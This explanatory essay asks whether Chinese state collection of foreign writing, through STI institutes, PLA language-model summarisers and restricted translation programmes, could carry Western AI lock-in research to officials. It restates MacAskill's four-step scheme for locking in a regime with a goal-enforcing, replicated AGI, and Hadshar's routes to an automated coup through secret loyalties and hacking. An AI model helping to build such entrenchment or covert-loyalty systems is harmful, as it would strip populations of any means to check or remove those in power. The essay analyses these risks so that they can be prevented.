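# How the Chinese state monitors and translates Western writing on AI strategy and AI risk

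## The worry that authoritarian governments learn from research on AI and power

The Chinese state runs a large system for collecting, translating and summarising foreign publications, including Western writing on artificial intelligence. That writing includes technical safety research, policy proposals, forecasts, and a small, newer body of work on how AI could concentrate political power or make it permanent. People who write about permanent power publish to help prevent it, but a government that might welcome it can also read their work.

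Suppose a researcher has written a paper on how a regime could use AI to make itself impossible to remove. The paper goes into some detail, because nobody can guard against a mechanism that nobody has described. Before posting it, she wants to know whether Chinese officials will read it and whether it matters if they do. These are separate questions, since a ministry might file a translation that no one opens again, or a senior official might read the whole paper and learn nothing new.

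### What lock-in is, and why it might last

AI-enabled lock-in occurs when advanced AI lets a ruler, group or set of values stay in control for a very long time with little chance of reversal. Lock-in analysis is research on how this could happen and how to prevent it. It overlaps with work on AI-enabled coups, such as the research group Forethought's report on how a small group could seize a state by relying on AI systems instead of human supporters. A government already in power doesn't need a coup and only has to keep the control it has.

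The word "lock-in" is slightly misleading because, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), it suggests a condition nobody can leave, while in many important cases the people in charge could change course but won't. The best definition he knows comes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of society locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. There is no exact threshold for "notably uncertain", so lock-in comes in degrees. This definition suits the Chinese case, where one party has governed since 1949 and the open question is how much of the remaining uncertainty AI could remove.

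80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) says that even the most successful totalitarian regimes rarely last more than a few decades, and that internal resistance, war or succession problems tend to end them. The argument for lock-in is that AI could weaken each of these threats.

Strikes work because the state needs the workers, and uprisings work when soldiers and police refuse to shoot, or when there are too few of them. If machines do the economic and military work, the population has no labour to withhold and no force to match the regime's. MacAskill also imagines a state that designs the preferences of its future citizens, most of whom would be AI. Such a state would need little surveillance, because it would know that nobody was going to rebel.

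Succession is the next obstacle, because dictators die and their heirs want other things. MacAskill sets out how a ruler might get round this with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can do:

1. Train an AGI that understands a chosen constitution and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. Give that AGI the means of enforcement, for instance by building every military and police system to obey the constitution.
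3. Keep copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack destroys it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, and use it to check whether later versions have drifted.

He gives the example of a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train a close imitation of himself, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

That leaves outside enemies, which a single global hegemon would not have. China is not a global hegemon, but the argument can still apply to it. MacAskill notes that one country could do all of this inside its own borders, and that the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds another possibility in a footnote. If AI lets states make commitments they can never break, a state might use threats to force others to recognize its regime permanently.

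*Algorithmic A-Legality*, an essay from 2025, argues the opposite, that AI makes authoritarian states less secure in the longer term. It gives three reasons. The technology crosses borders, the "machine loyalty" of autonomous systems is not real loyalty because they develop in ways a regime can neither predict nor punish, and automation makes a growing number of citizens redundant and angry. The point about angry citizens seems the weakest, since according to the lock-in argument they would have no leverage however angry they were. The point about loyalty is much stronger, because every step in MacAskill's recipe depends on the ruler being able to give the system his goals and keep them in place. If he can't, he may build something that lasts but that he doesn't control.

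### The backfire argument

Rose Hadshar wrote the *Extreme power concentration* profile in 2025 for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to work on. The profile ranks AI-enabled power concentration among the most pressing problems. As of September 2025, Hadshar counted only a few dozen people working on it and one public grant programme, worth $4 million. 80,000 Hours nevertheless advises most people to keep the risk in mind and work on something else for now, partly because the subject is "a bit of a minefield".

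Hadshar argues that drawing attention to the risk also brings it to the attention of people who want power. She describes three ways this could go wrong. Those who stand to gain from concentrated power might start opposing safeguards. Power-seekers might learn how small groups could end up in control. Or each party might try to seize power because it believes the others are about to. She also warns that a safeguard against one actor can strengthen another. For example, tighter government oversight of AI companies makes a takeover by a company harder but a takeover by officials easier.

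She was writing about power-seekers in general. How does this apply to a foreign government that already controls its own country?

The worry about ideas applies directly here, and it is what most people have in mind when they ask whether Beijing is reading. Opposition matters less, at least where the safeguards are American laws or company policies over which Beijing has no vote, though it could matter for anything that needs a treaty. Authors could most easily overlook the scramble, because it requires no new technique. Hadshar notes that a power grab in the United States or China could turn into world dominance if that country also led in AI. An American author who works through such a case is warning about her own country, but a reader in Beijing could take her paper as evidence of what Washington is considering.

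As a precaution, 80,000 Hours suggests that people who doubt their own judgement on such matters, and have nobody with good judgement to give them feedback, should probably choose another subject. It advises those who do write to prefer less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and to favour work that is hard to misuse. Transparency measures and audits of AI systems, for example, help a power-seeker less than detailed threat models do.

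Gentler wording could plausibly calm a scramble, but it doesn't stop ideas from spreading, since a competent translator will convey the mechanism whatever the author calls it. Only the advice to favour mitigations affects the content, and it is harder to follow than it seems. Anyone proposing an audit for secret loyalties, meaning AI systems that covertly serve one person or group, has to explain what a secret loyalty is and where one might hide. The profile itself names three routes to an automated military coup (forces trained to obey an official above the law, secret loyalties, and hacking) and mentions that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These details fall far short of a manual, but they show that a warning has to describe a specific danger.

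The backfire argument also rests, so far, on plausibility. Hadshar gives no example of a government that took an idea from research of this kind. Political scientists study how autocrats borrow from one another, which they call authoritarian learning, and their cases give some sense of what such borrowing looks like. In *The Authoritarian International*, Hall (2023) describes a 2012 visit to Algiers by Nikolai Patrushev, then head of Russia's Security Council, to see his Algerian counterpart. The council's website listed the subject as developments in the Middle East. According to Hall, Patrushev was on a fact-finding trip, because Algeria had reacted quickly to protests linked to the Arab Spring and had avoided both the outcomes in Egypt and Tunisia and the civil wars in Libya, Syria and Yemen.

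Authoritarian governments do, then, look abroad for lessons in survival. But Patrushev went to Algiers to ask a security service about something it had just done. A speculative paper about machines that nobody has yet built is a very different source. One Russian visit can't show how Chinese officials use what they read, and a security service that learns from such visits may well learn from journals too.

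The Chinese Communist Party often openly discusses how to stay in power, so it doesn't need Western authors to suggest that goal. In Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (October 2026), the party's leadership claimed to have two answers to what it calls the "historical cycle of rise and fall": supervision of the government by ordinary people and the party's reform of itself. A worried author could reply that neither answer is a technology, and that research on AI could still suggest a third.

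### Four links between a paper and a policy

"Beijing will read it, and that matters" sounds like one claim. It is at least four, and each can fail while the ones before it hold:

1. Someone in the Chinese system collects the text.
2. The text, or a summary of it, reaches a person able to act on it.
3. It tells that person something new.
4. The new information changes what that person does.

The probability that a paper has an effect is the probability that it is collected, times the probability that it then reaches the right person, and so on for the remaining steps. With four steps at even odds, the chance would be one in sixteen. Those odds are made up, and the real ones surely differ from step to step, but the arithmetic shows why strong evidence of collection alone should worry an author less than it first seems to. The calculation can also make the risk look too small, because the chances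 are not independent from paper to paper. One official who takes an interest in the subject can bring many papers through at once.

Collecting a Western text, bringing it to leaders' attention and using it to make policy are separate steps, and each needs its own evidence. A Chinese translation on a public website proves that somebody collected the text, but it is little evidence that a minister saw it. A speech that echoes a Western phrase suggests that the phrase reached some way up the hierarchy, though the speaker may have taken it from a Chinese scholar who came up with it independently. A Chinese policy that resembles a Western proposal may have the same cause as the proposal without having been influenced by it.

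People most often overlook whether a publication tells its readers anything new. Its effect is the difference between what readers know and do after reading it and what they would have known and done without it. A government with its own AI laboratories, its own security services and decades of practice at holding power already knows a great deal. The test is different in the scramble case, where a reader may have known the technique for years but learns that Americans are thinking about it.

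The change at the end of the chain need not be bad, either. An official who learns from a foreign paper that military AI could be made secretly loyal to a rival faction might order an audit.

### Who could act on it

The second link depends on who holds power in China. The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) explains that the party leader outranks the government counterpart at every level, down to small towns. The Central Committee, with 205 members, is at the top of the party. It includes the Politburo, which had 23 members in April 2026, and the Politburo includes a Standing Committee of seven, which makes the most important decisions. Xi Jinping has led the party since 2012. Premier Li Qiang, the party's second-ranking official, heads the State Council, which is China's cabinet, and oversees 21 ministries, three commissions, the central bank and the national audit office.

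Ministers and Politburo members have staff to read for them, and research institutes do much of the reading and drafting. Many ministries have their own institutes, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Role of China's Think Tanks in Policymaking*. The State Council has a Development Research Center for economic and social policy, and the Central Party School trains officials from county level upwards. Most Chinese think tanks are public bodies rather than independent charities, and how far the leadership interferes with one depends on the level of its affiliation, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study by MERICS, a Berlin institute that specialises in China. A scholar at a Chinese think tank can bring a foreign author's work to officials through a channel few Western academics could match, but the scholar's political mission shapes what gets passed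 on.

The Ministry of State Security (MSS), founded in 1983, is China's main civilian intelligence agency. Greitens (2025), in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, lists its tasks as counter-intelligence, foreign intelligence, some domestic surveillance, and political security, the official term for protecting party rule, the political system and the official ideology. Its focus has been domestic from the start, which people who know it from news of its hacking tend to miss. Its affiliated think tank, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), houses the country's leading research institute on Xi's security doctrine.

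The People's Liberation Army (PLA) formally serves the party, not the country, and answers to the party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. After his purges, the only general left on the commission was Zhang Shengmin, whom the party raised to the Politburo in October 2026, as the Associated Press reported in NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). Hadshar lists as a flaw in command structure any military AI that is loyal to a head of state or an official instead of the rule of law. An American officer might learn something from that warning, but a Chinese officer already serves in an army whose first loyalty is to a party, and would hardly need a foreign paper to suggest building AI with the same loyalty.

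## The state system for collecting foreign scientific and policy writing

China's state system for collecting foreign writing dates from the 1950s and is called science and technology intelligence (STI). The Chinese word *qingbao* means both "information" and "intelligence", so observers can see the same office as a library or a spy service, though most of its daily work is closer to a library's.

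### How the system grew

In August 1956 the State Council issued a science plan that ran to 1967. One article made scientific and technical information workers responsible for reporting new results at home and abroad, so that Chinese departments could absorb modern science faster and avoid duplicating work. *China's Use of Open Sources*, a chapter of *Chinese Industrial Espionage* (Hannas, Mulvenon and Puglisi, 2013), reports that the Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an information institute in 1956, which became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), the centre of the network, in 1958. The chapter also reports that delegates to a national meeting in 1958 wrote the system's basic documents, including secrecy rules, training requirements and a proposed structure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University,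 dates the system's statutes to 1958.

By 1966 the network offered 11,000 foreign periodicals, more than five million foreign patents, and half a million research reports, government publications, conference proceedings and theses. The collection thus included foreign government documents, but patents outnumbered them by at least ten to one. The Cultural Revolution then disrupted the work, and no national meeting took place between 1963 and 1975.

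A 1989 notice from the State Science and Technology Commission, the forerunner of today's science ministry, divided the work among five national bodies:

- ISTIC, for engineering, high technology and management science
- the library of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for the natural sciences
- a military centre, for weapons, equipment and military engineering
- a library of patents
- a centre for technical standards

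Below the five national bodies, ministries had their own centres, each collecting for its specialty. Provinces, cities and counties had centres too, and universities and large firms had been running STI units since the 1960s. ISTIC stored documents, trained graduate students and, from the mid-1980s, ran searches for clients on request. None of the five national bodies was responsible for covering foreign politics, and the closest subject any of them covered was management science, at ISTIC.

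In 2000 the State Council combined ISTIC, the academy's library and three other technical libraries in a National Science and Technology Library, which shares documents online. Reformers at the time also wanted open-source workers to act as a think tank for the party and government, supplying top leaders with information, which gave the system a reason to collect material on subjects other than engineering.

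CSET describes the collection system as centrally directed but distributed, with separate organisations interlocking at every level. Direction was loose in 1989, when the Commission complained that some areas had many duplicate documents while others had too few. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission, which now exercises unified leadership over China's science agenda, according to the Hoover Institution (2025). It presumably sets collectors' priorities, which is much less control than choosing what they read.

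### How many people do the work

CSET's estimate of about 100,000 workers is the number that people usually quote. Earlier counts were much lower:

| Year | People | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | More than 25,000 | Staff of STI institutes | Hannas and colleagues |
| 1985 | 60,000 | The same, plus about 3,000 small units in companies and laboratories | Hannas and colleagues |
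| 1995 | About 20,000 | Staff of 433 institutes | Hannas and colleagues |
| 2005 | 15,782 | Staff of 353 institutes | Hannas and colleagues |
| 2021 | About 100,000 | Open-source collectors, analysts and field operatives | CSET |

CSET probably counted more kinds of worker, since the workforce is unlikely to have grown sixfold after 2005. Including the small units in companies had already more than doubled the 1985 figure. CSET's summary does not show how the total of 100,000 was derived, or how many of these people are analysts and how many collect documents or work in the field. A later CSET news item, *Open Source Intelligence Is Indispensable for Countering Threats*, drops the distinction and refers to "100,000 analysts".

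The total number of workers hardly matters to whether a paper on lock-in gets read. These workers cover everything from metallurgy to medicine, but the literature on AI and entrenched power is so small that one analyst with a few free weeks could read most of it. The system clearly has the capacity to cover this literature, so whether it does would depend on whether any client has asked.

### The route of one foreign report

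The fullest account of this work is *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), a manual in which two insiders explain to graduate students how a collector should proceed. It is 35 years old and concerns military technology, so the order of its steps is a better guide to current practice than the details are. Suppose a think tank in Washington posts a free forty-page report on AI policy in English.

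A unit first decides what to collect. Its collection policy depends on its place in the hierarchy, its clients and its budget, and a plan turns that policy into targets. Huo and Wang describe two methods of collection. In "directed" collection, the unit takes everything a particular source produces. One of their examples is the complete research reports of a strategic institute in London, presumably the International Institute for Strategic Studies. In "assigned subject" collection, the client names a topic and the collector searches for material on it. A unit could therefore collect a famous think tank's report automatically, before anyone had judged its contents, but it would collect an essay on a little-known website only if a client had already asked about the subject or a collector guessed that one soon would.

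The collector checks whether the item falls within the unit's range, whether the unit already has it, what it costs and whether anyone can read it. Most foreign writing is presumably rejected at this stage, though there is no figure for how much. Collectors also have to judge material outside their own expertise. Huo and Wang write that "the less the selector knows, the easier the selection", and they admit that collectors judge such material badly.

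Acquiring documents used to be the next obstacle. In 1991 collectors bought most foreign documents, and prices were rising by 15 to 20 per cent a year while budgets stayed fixed. The manual also lists eavesdropping and theft, under "other procedures". A free PDF removes this obstacle unless the website blocks visitors from China.

The next step depends on how the text will be used. According to Huo and Wang, some material goes into the unit's holdings, some goes into a database in a standard format, and some goes to the client after further work. Somebody may translate the whole report, but a short abstract takes far less work. For example, CISS (2024), a security think tank at Tsinghua University but not an STI unit, reduced a World Economic Forum article to one Chinese paragraph in its digest for 11 and 12 July 2024, followed by the web address and the compiler's name. A paragraph can state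 a conclusion, such as "AI may let rulers do without soldiers", but has no room for forty pages on how. If the worry is that a paper will teach a technique, that is the part a digest is most likely to leave out, although the address tells an interested reader where to find it.

Once the report is in the database, it may go unread. Huo and Wang complained that the country's roughly 4,000 intelligence organisations gathered great amounts of information for few users, while people who needed particular facts couldn't get them. Computer networks have since made retrieval easier, though a user still has to enter the right search. By 2005 the STI institutes served 27 million users.

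Huo and Wang distinguish information, which is knowledge in material form, such as a document, from intelligence, which is the knowledge somebody extracts from it to solve a specific problem. By that definition, a translated report in a database becomes intelligence only when an analyst has a question that it helps to answer.

The last steps are delivering the material to the client and asking for feedback. Material can fail at this stage too, by arriving late or addressing the wrong question. Few clients can state their real needs when asked, and military clients are sometimes unwilling to. Huo and Wang add that collectors find it very easy to skip the feedback step. A unit may therefore record a successful delivery without learning whether anyone read the material.

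### What embassy science sections reported

China's science ministry also collects abroad through more than 140 science diplomats in embassies and consulates across 52 countries. It publishes a monthly bulletin of the "international technological cooperation opportunities" they find. For *China's Foreign Technology Wish List*, Fedasiuk, Weinstein and Puglisi (2021) gathered every entry from 2015 to 2020, 642 projects in all. They sorted these by hand into the ten industries prioritized by Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, with an "other" category for the rest.

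The entries were mostly about products that Chinese firms might buy, license or help to make. A quarter concerned medicines and medical devices, 17 per cent information technology and 12 per cent new materials. Some products, such as an Israeli drone, were for military use. Others had no strategic importance, including a biodegradable coffee cup recommended by the embassy in Dublin.

CSET's researchers found keywords for AI or machine learning in 171 entries, or 27 per cent. These entries were about AI products, such as video recognition, a wearable device that transcribes speech, and laser sensors for self-driving vehicles. Of the 529 entries that identified who was behind a project, half named companies, 31 per cent universities and 15 per cent government laboratories. The remaining twenty or so named others.

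The process starts with Chinese companies and institutes, which fill in forms describing the foreign technology they lack. The ministry passes these on to its diplomats, who look for partners and help to arrange meetings. To see whether this worked, Fedasiuk and colleagues picked 30 target companies at random. Fourteen had since done business with Chinese firms or otherwise exposed their technology, eight had not, and there was too little information on the other eight. The researchers read this as success, but the timing sometimes undermines that reading. For example, a Chinese company bought Norway's Goodtech five days before the embassy in Oslo filed its report recommending an investment.

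The 642 entries show that the public side of embassy science reporting is about finding business partners, but they don't show whether science diplomats follow AI policy. The ministry publishes the bulletin to find those partners, so an essay on AI risk would not belong in it even if every embassy were reading such essays. Reports on foreign policy debates would go through other channels, which the study did not cover.

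### Army collection and language models

The PLA draws on outside suppliers for much of its open-source work. *Private Eyes* (Haver 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes a growing group of private companies, state-owned firms, research institutes and universities that provide the PLA with data, platforms and research. The PLA wants this material mainly for military intelligence.

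Two years later Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, went through army newspapers, academic papers, patent applications and purchasing records to find out how the PLA uses generative AI for intelligence. Two of the patent applications bear directly on foreign reading:

- In December 2024 an information centre at the Academy of Military Science proposed to fine-tune a general language model, meaning to train it further on examples of one task, so that it would write accurate Chinese news briefs from English-language websites.
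- In September 2024 another institute of the same academy proposed to pair a large model with small, cheap ones. The method is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The applicants promised quick, high-quality intelligence summaries at low cost.

The research academy of a state-owned arms maker designed a model to support every stage of intelligence work, including translating, summarizing and sorting texts in many languages. The academy received a patent for the model in May 2025.

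A patent shows that someone designed a system but doesn't show that anyone uses it. Haver rates actual use as likely and has some evidence for it. Purchasing records point to generative AI for open-source and STI work, and a defence contractor says it has supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence model built on DeepSeek, a Chinese family of language models. Haver did not test the technical claims, and she warns that developers and sellers of such tools have reason to exaggerate.

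The army's own researchers were wary of using language models for open-source intelligence. One group that had adapted Meta's Llama, an American model, for this work concluded in June 2024 that the language models then available produced too much false information to be used directly. Others feared that foreign agencies would plant forged technical documents for the models to pick up. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those from 2023 and 2024, so the first problem is probably less serious now, but they also produce more convincing forgeries.

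Software that summarizes foreign writing in Chinese removes two obstacles that Huo and Wang described, language and the collector's ignorance of the subject. When a person had to read each item, a unit had to reject most of them at the outset. If a program can write a Chinese brief of every new page on a list of websites, the unit can collect everything and sort it later. An essay on lock-in that no collector would have chosen in 1991 may now have a Chinese abstract within hours. Its chance of reaching a minister has risen far less, because ministers have no more time to read than before.

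CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026) reports that the PLA is interested in AI systems that process large amounts of open-source data to support strategic decisions, and warns that relying on AI to interpret world events could complicate efforts to control escalation. Such a system could use an essay in an assessment without any officer having opened it. If it didn't distinguish carefully between sources, it could file an American researcher's warning with actual statements of American policy. This is speculation, but it makes the scramble worry a little harder to dismiss.

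Ideology could also interfere. Researchers at China's main police university worried in 2024 that ChatGPT would bring Western values into intelligence work. Haver raises the opposite problem, that a model built to follow the party's ideology could make analysis less objective. Such a model seems likely to give a poor summary of a paper on how one-party rule might become permanent.

### What STI units have published on AI policy

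Puglisi (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources*, described the system's purpose as identifying useful technologies and easing their transfer to China, so its enormous size alone does not show that anyone in it reads essays on AI risk. Huo and Wang, who worked in the system, objected to much the same bias. They wrote that many departments put too much weight on purely technical material and neglected anything that combined technology with economic or military questions.

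Recent STI work on AI often fits that description. *技术情报视域下人工智能技术创新发展建议* (roughly, "Suggestions for AI innovation from the standpoint of technology intelligence"; Xu and Deng, 2025) comes from Beijing's municipal STI institute. It uses papers, patents and the institute's own data-collection tool to assess international competition in AI, and it analyses American restrictions on technology for China. It treats other countries' policies as an obstacle to Chinese progress.

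Shanghai Jiao Tong University Library's digest *科技情报观察* (2023) ("S&T Intelligence Observer") devoted its March issue to AI. One of the fourteen items summarised a report on how well the US government had carried out nine of its AI policies. Others covered a US Navy exercise, a deal between Deutsche Bank and the chipmaker Nvidia, and a start-up that uses AI to help prevent blindness.

At least one STI unit has clearly studied AI policy for its own sake. *人工智能监管政策与措施的国际比较及启示* ("An international comparison of AI regulation and its lessons"; Wang, Chen and Xiong, 2024) comes from a documentation and information centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Chengdu. It compares the regulators, the scope of the rules and the general approach in the European Union, the United States and Britain, and makes recommendations for Chinese decision-makers to consider. STI staff thus carried out the whole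 process, from studying foreign documents to giving policy advice. The academy's strategy institute, CASISD, also publishes a monthly bulletin on science policy, so part of the system follows policy routinely.

The few documented cases of this kind concern regulation and government programmes, and none is about catastrophic risk or entrenched power. Work outside the STI system comes closer to those subjects. CISS's *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (2024) previews the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes, and is part of a series that follows foreign think-tank reports and papers on AI and security. *人工智能的国外社会科学研究热点综述* ("Hot topics in foreign social science on AI"), a literature review in a Chinese university journal, has a heading on political stability.

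The lack of public examples is weak evidence that nobody in the system reads such essays, since whatever a unit writes for a client may never appear in public. Published work does show some of the places Chinese analysts look. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), who include staff of the state foundation that funds Chinese science, surveyed the field in *关于人工智能全球治理的分析* ("An analysis of the global governance of AI"). They used 920 publications in the Web of Science, a commercial index of academic literature, and found that research centred on ethics, on law and policy, and on technical problems. Xu and Deng used the same index, as did the literature review that mentions political stability. All three samples would miss an essay that Forethought or 80,000 Hours posts only on its own website, though any of them could include a journal article making the same argument.

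## Restricted translations of foreign political books

The STI centres dealt mainly with technical writing. The party used restricted circulation (*neibu*) to publish foreign books that attacked communist rule or explained how ruling groups keep and lose power. Only approved readers, usually officials and selected scholars, could get them. These books are the closest precedent for lock-in analysis, which is too new to have much of a record in China.

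In 1957 Mao Zedong asked for restricted editions of the works of Chiang Kai-shek, the rival he had driven out of mainland China, and of Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader. He also asked for one of *Jin Ping Mei*, an erotic Ming dynasty novel, which had a print run of 2,000. According to Sun Peidong (2016), in *文革時期京滬知青階層化的個人閱讀* (roughly, "Class and private reading among educated youth from Beijing and Shanghai in the Cultural Revolution"), only married officials over 45 of provincial or army rank and a few professors were allowed to read it. Hardly any other restricted book's print run and readers are recorded so precisely.

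### Who chose the books, and why

The main programme of political translation grew out of China's quarrel with the Soviet Union around 1960. Each side accused the other of betraying Marxism, and Chinese officials needed to know what writers accused of this had said. On instructions from the party's propaganda department, the Central Compilation and Translation Bureau set up an office to work with state publishers on books by Leon Trotsky, Nikolai Bukharin and others. The first book came out in 1961. Output peaked in 1963 and 1964, at more than a hundred titles.

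The restricted translations of political books were called "grey-cover" books, after their plain paper covers. Carter explains in *Grey books and yellow books, Nazis and Trotsky* that grey covers were for political and sociological works and yellow ones for literature. Publishers marked the grey books "for internal reference" or "for criticism" and sorted them into three classes by how harmful they seemed. Trotsky's works were in the most harmful class, which had the strictest limits on who could buy them.

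Song Yongyi (1997), in *文革中的黃皮書和灰皮書* ("Yellow-cover and grey-cover books in the Cultural Revolution"), lists 37 restricted titles that former readers remembered as influential. Six of them give an idea of the range:

| Book | First published | Restricted Chinese edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trotsky, *The Revolution Betrayed* | 1936 | December 1963 | How officials took over the Soviet state |
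| Hayek, *The Road to Serfdom* | 1944 | April 1962 | How economic planning leads to dictatorship |
| Djilas, *The New Class* | 1957 | February 1963 | How communist officials became a ruling class |
| Shirer, *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich* | 1960 | December 1965 | Nazi Germany |
| Kissinger, *The Necessity for Choice* | 1961 | November 1972 | American foreign policy |
| Solzhenitsyn, *One Day in the Life of Ivan Denisovich* | 1962 | February 1963 | A Soviet labour camp |

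Trotsky and the Yugoslav communist Milovan Djilas come closest to lock-in analysis, because both explain how a group inside a ruling party entrenches itself. Translation delays varied widely, from months for Solzhenitsyn's novel to 27 years for Trotsky's book. The translation of Kissinger's book came out nine months after he and President Nixon visited Beijing, too late to help anyone prepare for the talks, although a restricted book about Nixon had appeared in the month of the visit.

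The party sometimes used people whose politics it distrusted to translate books it thought too corrupting for the public. Song's list credits several Soviet novels to a translation group at a "May Seventh cadre school", one of the rural camps where officials and intellectuals did manual labour as re-education.

In 1958 Lu Dingyi, the head of the propaganda department, gave the official reason for translating such books. He said Western philosophy, social science and art were "poisonous weeds" that people should study in order to recognise weeds and turn them into fertiliser. Leaders could also have more specific reasons. The premier, Zhou Enlai, reportedly suggested translating Yukio Mishima, a novelist who had killed himself in 1970 after a failed coup, because Zhou feared a revival of Japanese militarism.

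Volland argues in *Clandestine Cosmopolitanism* (2017) that editors mostly chose what was new or influential abroad, whatever the party line was at home. Both explanations can be true, but they differ on how editors would treat an obscure essay on a dangerous subject. By Lu's reasoning, they would have a reason to translate it, while the editors Volland describes would probably never notice it.

Volland also describes the February 1975 issue of the restricted journal *Zhaiyi* ("Digest of Translations"), which gave almost 100 pages to a summary of *Come Nineveh, Come Tyre*, an American political novel by Allen Drury in which Moscow and Beijing outwit a feeble president and achieve world dominance. The issue also summarised a Soviet science fiction novel, and the issue's introduction recommended both books as evidence of "how the two superpowers imagine the future". Presenting an American paper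 on AI in the same way could feed the scramble that Hadshar fears.

### Who was allowed to read them

Approved readers included press and propaganda staff, scientists and senior officials, whose training or political reliability was supposed to protect them from the books' influence. They read the books in closed sections of libraries or bought them with a special card. Access also depended on rank. Of 34 restricted titles that five publishers issued in 1971 and 1972, 14 were for officials at provincial or army level and 20 went one tier lower, to officials at prefectural or division level.

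The official catalogue lists 18,301 restricted books from 1949 to 1986, but many of them were not about foreign politics. The largest category is industry and technology, with 4,400 titles. Song counts about 2,000 works of Western theory and literature up to the end of the Cultural Revolution in 1976. But Volland found restricted books that the catalogue leaves out.

Volland could not determine print runs for the restricted books he discusses, but he found them for two journals. *Zhaiyi* usually had a print run of 15,000 copies, and a sister journal on foreign philosophy, history and economics had one of 100,000. With that many copies, the permitted readers must have included a large part of the educated bureaucracy. The label "restricted" is therefore weak evidence that a text was meant for the leadership.

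### Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*

The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a government cannot plan a whole economy without also controlling people's lives, so planning leads to dictatorship even when the planners mean well. China had recently collectivised its farms and nationalised its industry. If Hayek was right, the party could not carry out its economic programme without coercion.

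The Commercial Press in Beijing published the restricted edition in April 1962. The translator was Teng Weizao, an economist who later became president of Nankai University. He had already translated Hayek's *Prices and Production* in 1958, according to *The diffusion of F. A. Hayek's thoughts in Mainland China and Taiwan* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2017). Teng's preface to the restricted edition attributes its publication to a wish for "another book like this that is full of poison" for scholars to criticise. Econlib (2013), which published extracts from the preface in Matt Dale's English translation, suggested that the timing, just after the disasters of collectivisation, was perhaps no accident. But the 1958 translation shows that Chinese publishers were interested in Hayek before the famine was apparent.

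Teng called Hayek's arguments "fabricated", said that Soviet experience had disproved them, and objected to comparing communist planning with Nazi planning. He paid little attention to the claim that planning slides into dictatorship. He ended by apologising for any mistakes in the translation and asking readers to comment.

Accounts of the intended readers differ. Teng's preface mentions academic circles, and Dale says the book could not leave the collections of high-level institutions. In *Reading Hayek in Beijing* (Wall Street Journal, 2013), the journalist Yang Jisheng describes it as "an 'internal reference' for top leaders". The preface is the better evidence, because Teng wrote it at the time and knew the purpose of the edition. A leader could presumably have asked for a copy, but nobody has named one who did.

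Zhu Yongjia's account is another reason to be careful with claims that a book was meant for top leaders. Zhu, who oversaw ideological work in Shanghai during the Cultural Revolution, told Sun that he used the city's foreign currency to buy books from Hong Kong and Taiwan. When inspectors came from Beijing, he told them the books were for Mao and two other leaders, but his own staff of writers read them.

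One line in Hayek's book comes close to describing a technique of control that an official could have learned. It quotes Trotsky, whose own book reached restricted readers in 1963, as saying that where the state is the only employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation". But by 1962 the Chinese state had controlled jobs and grain for years, and no official needed Hayek to explain the power this gave him. The line was more useful to readers who had lived under that power without understanding it.

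Yang was such a reader. His father starved to death in 1959, and for years Yang thought the case was isolated. He joined the party, worked for Xinhua, the state news agency, and believed in collectivism until he was 40. Hayek gave him "a new perspective on economics, politics, the state and society", he wrote in *How Hayek Helped Me Understand China's Tragedy*, published by RealClearMarkets in 2013. He later wrote *Tombstone*, a history of the famine that killed more than 30 million people, which the government bans on the mainland. He doesn't say which edition of Hayek he read. A public edition appeared in 1997, with cuts and another hostile preface. Some Chinese translations of AI essays still have cuts.

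Yang also believes that Hayek's thinking led China to turn to markets, "whether or not Beijing will admit it". If he is right, the restricted edition would be a major case of foreign writing changing policy, but he names no official who read the book and changed course. Reformers had seen planning fail for themselves, which is a simpler explanation for why they gave it up.

### How the books reached young people

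Officials' children had early access to restricted books. Li Datong's father headed propaganda work in a central department for agriculture and forestry, and publishers regularly sent him new books, including restricted ones. Li, who read them during the Cultural Revolution, told Sun that if officials had a privilege, it was information.

After 1966 the restrictions broke down more widely. Red Guards, the student militants of the Cultural Revolution, seized libraries and searched the homes of officials and intellectuals, and the books they found passed from hand to hand. When the government sent millions of young people to the countryside, some took books with them, while others copied whole volumes by hand or bought them from scrap dealers. In 1974 Zhu Xueqin, a worker at a chemical factory in Henan, used letters of introduction to buy 300 yuan's worth of restricted books from a shop in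 Shanghai. Some of the censors helped, including Zhu Yongjia, who stretched an instruction from Mao in order to print books for wider distribution because the young people in the villages had nothing to read.

The warnings helped readers choose what to read. Every grey-cover book needed a preface denouncing it, and the editors set the most reactionary passages in bold type, so a hurried reader could turn straight to them. The writer Deng Gang recalled following the newspapers and radio to find out which books were under attack, then looking for those books.

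Many readers applied the books to their own government. Pan Jing, sent to a rural district of Hebei, said that reading Trotsky and Djilas broke the habits of thought she had learned at school. Ding Dong borrowed a book attacking Khrushchev, and its stories of infighting among Soviet leaders made him think of China's. Zhou Gusheng belonged to a loose reading group at Fudan University in Shanghai that the authorities prosecuted as a major counter-revolutionary conspiracy. He told Song that no one could read a book like Shirer's history of Nazi Germany without questioning the state system.

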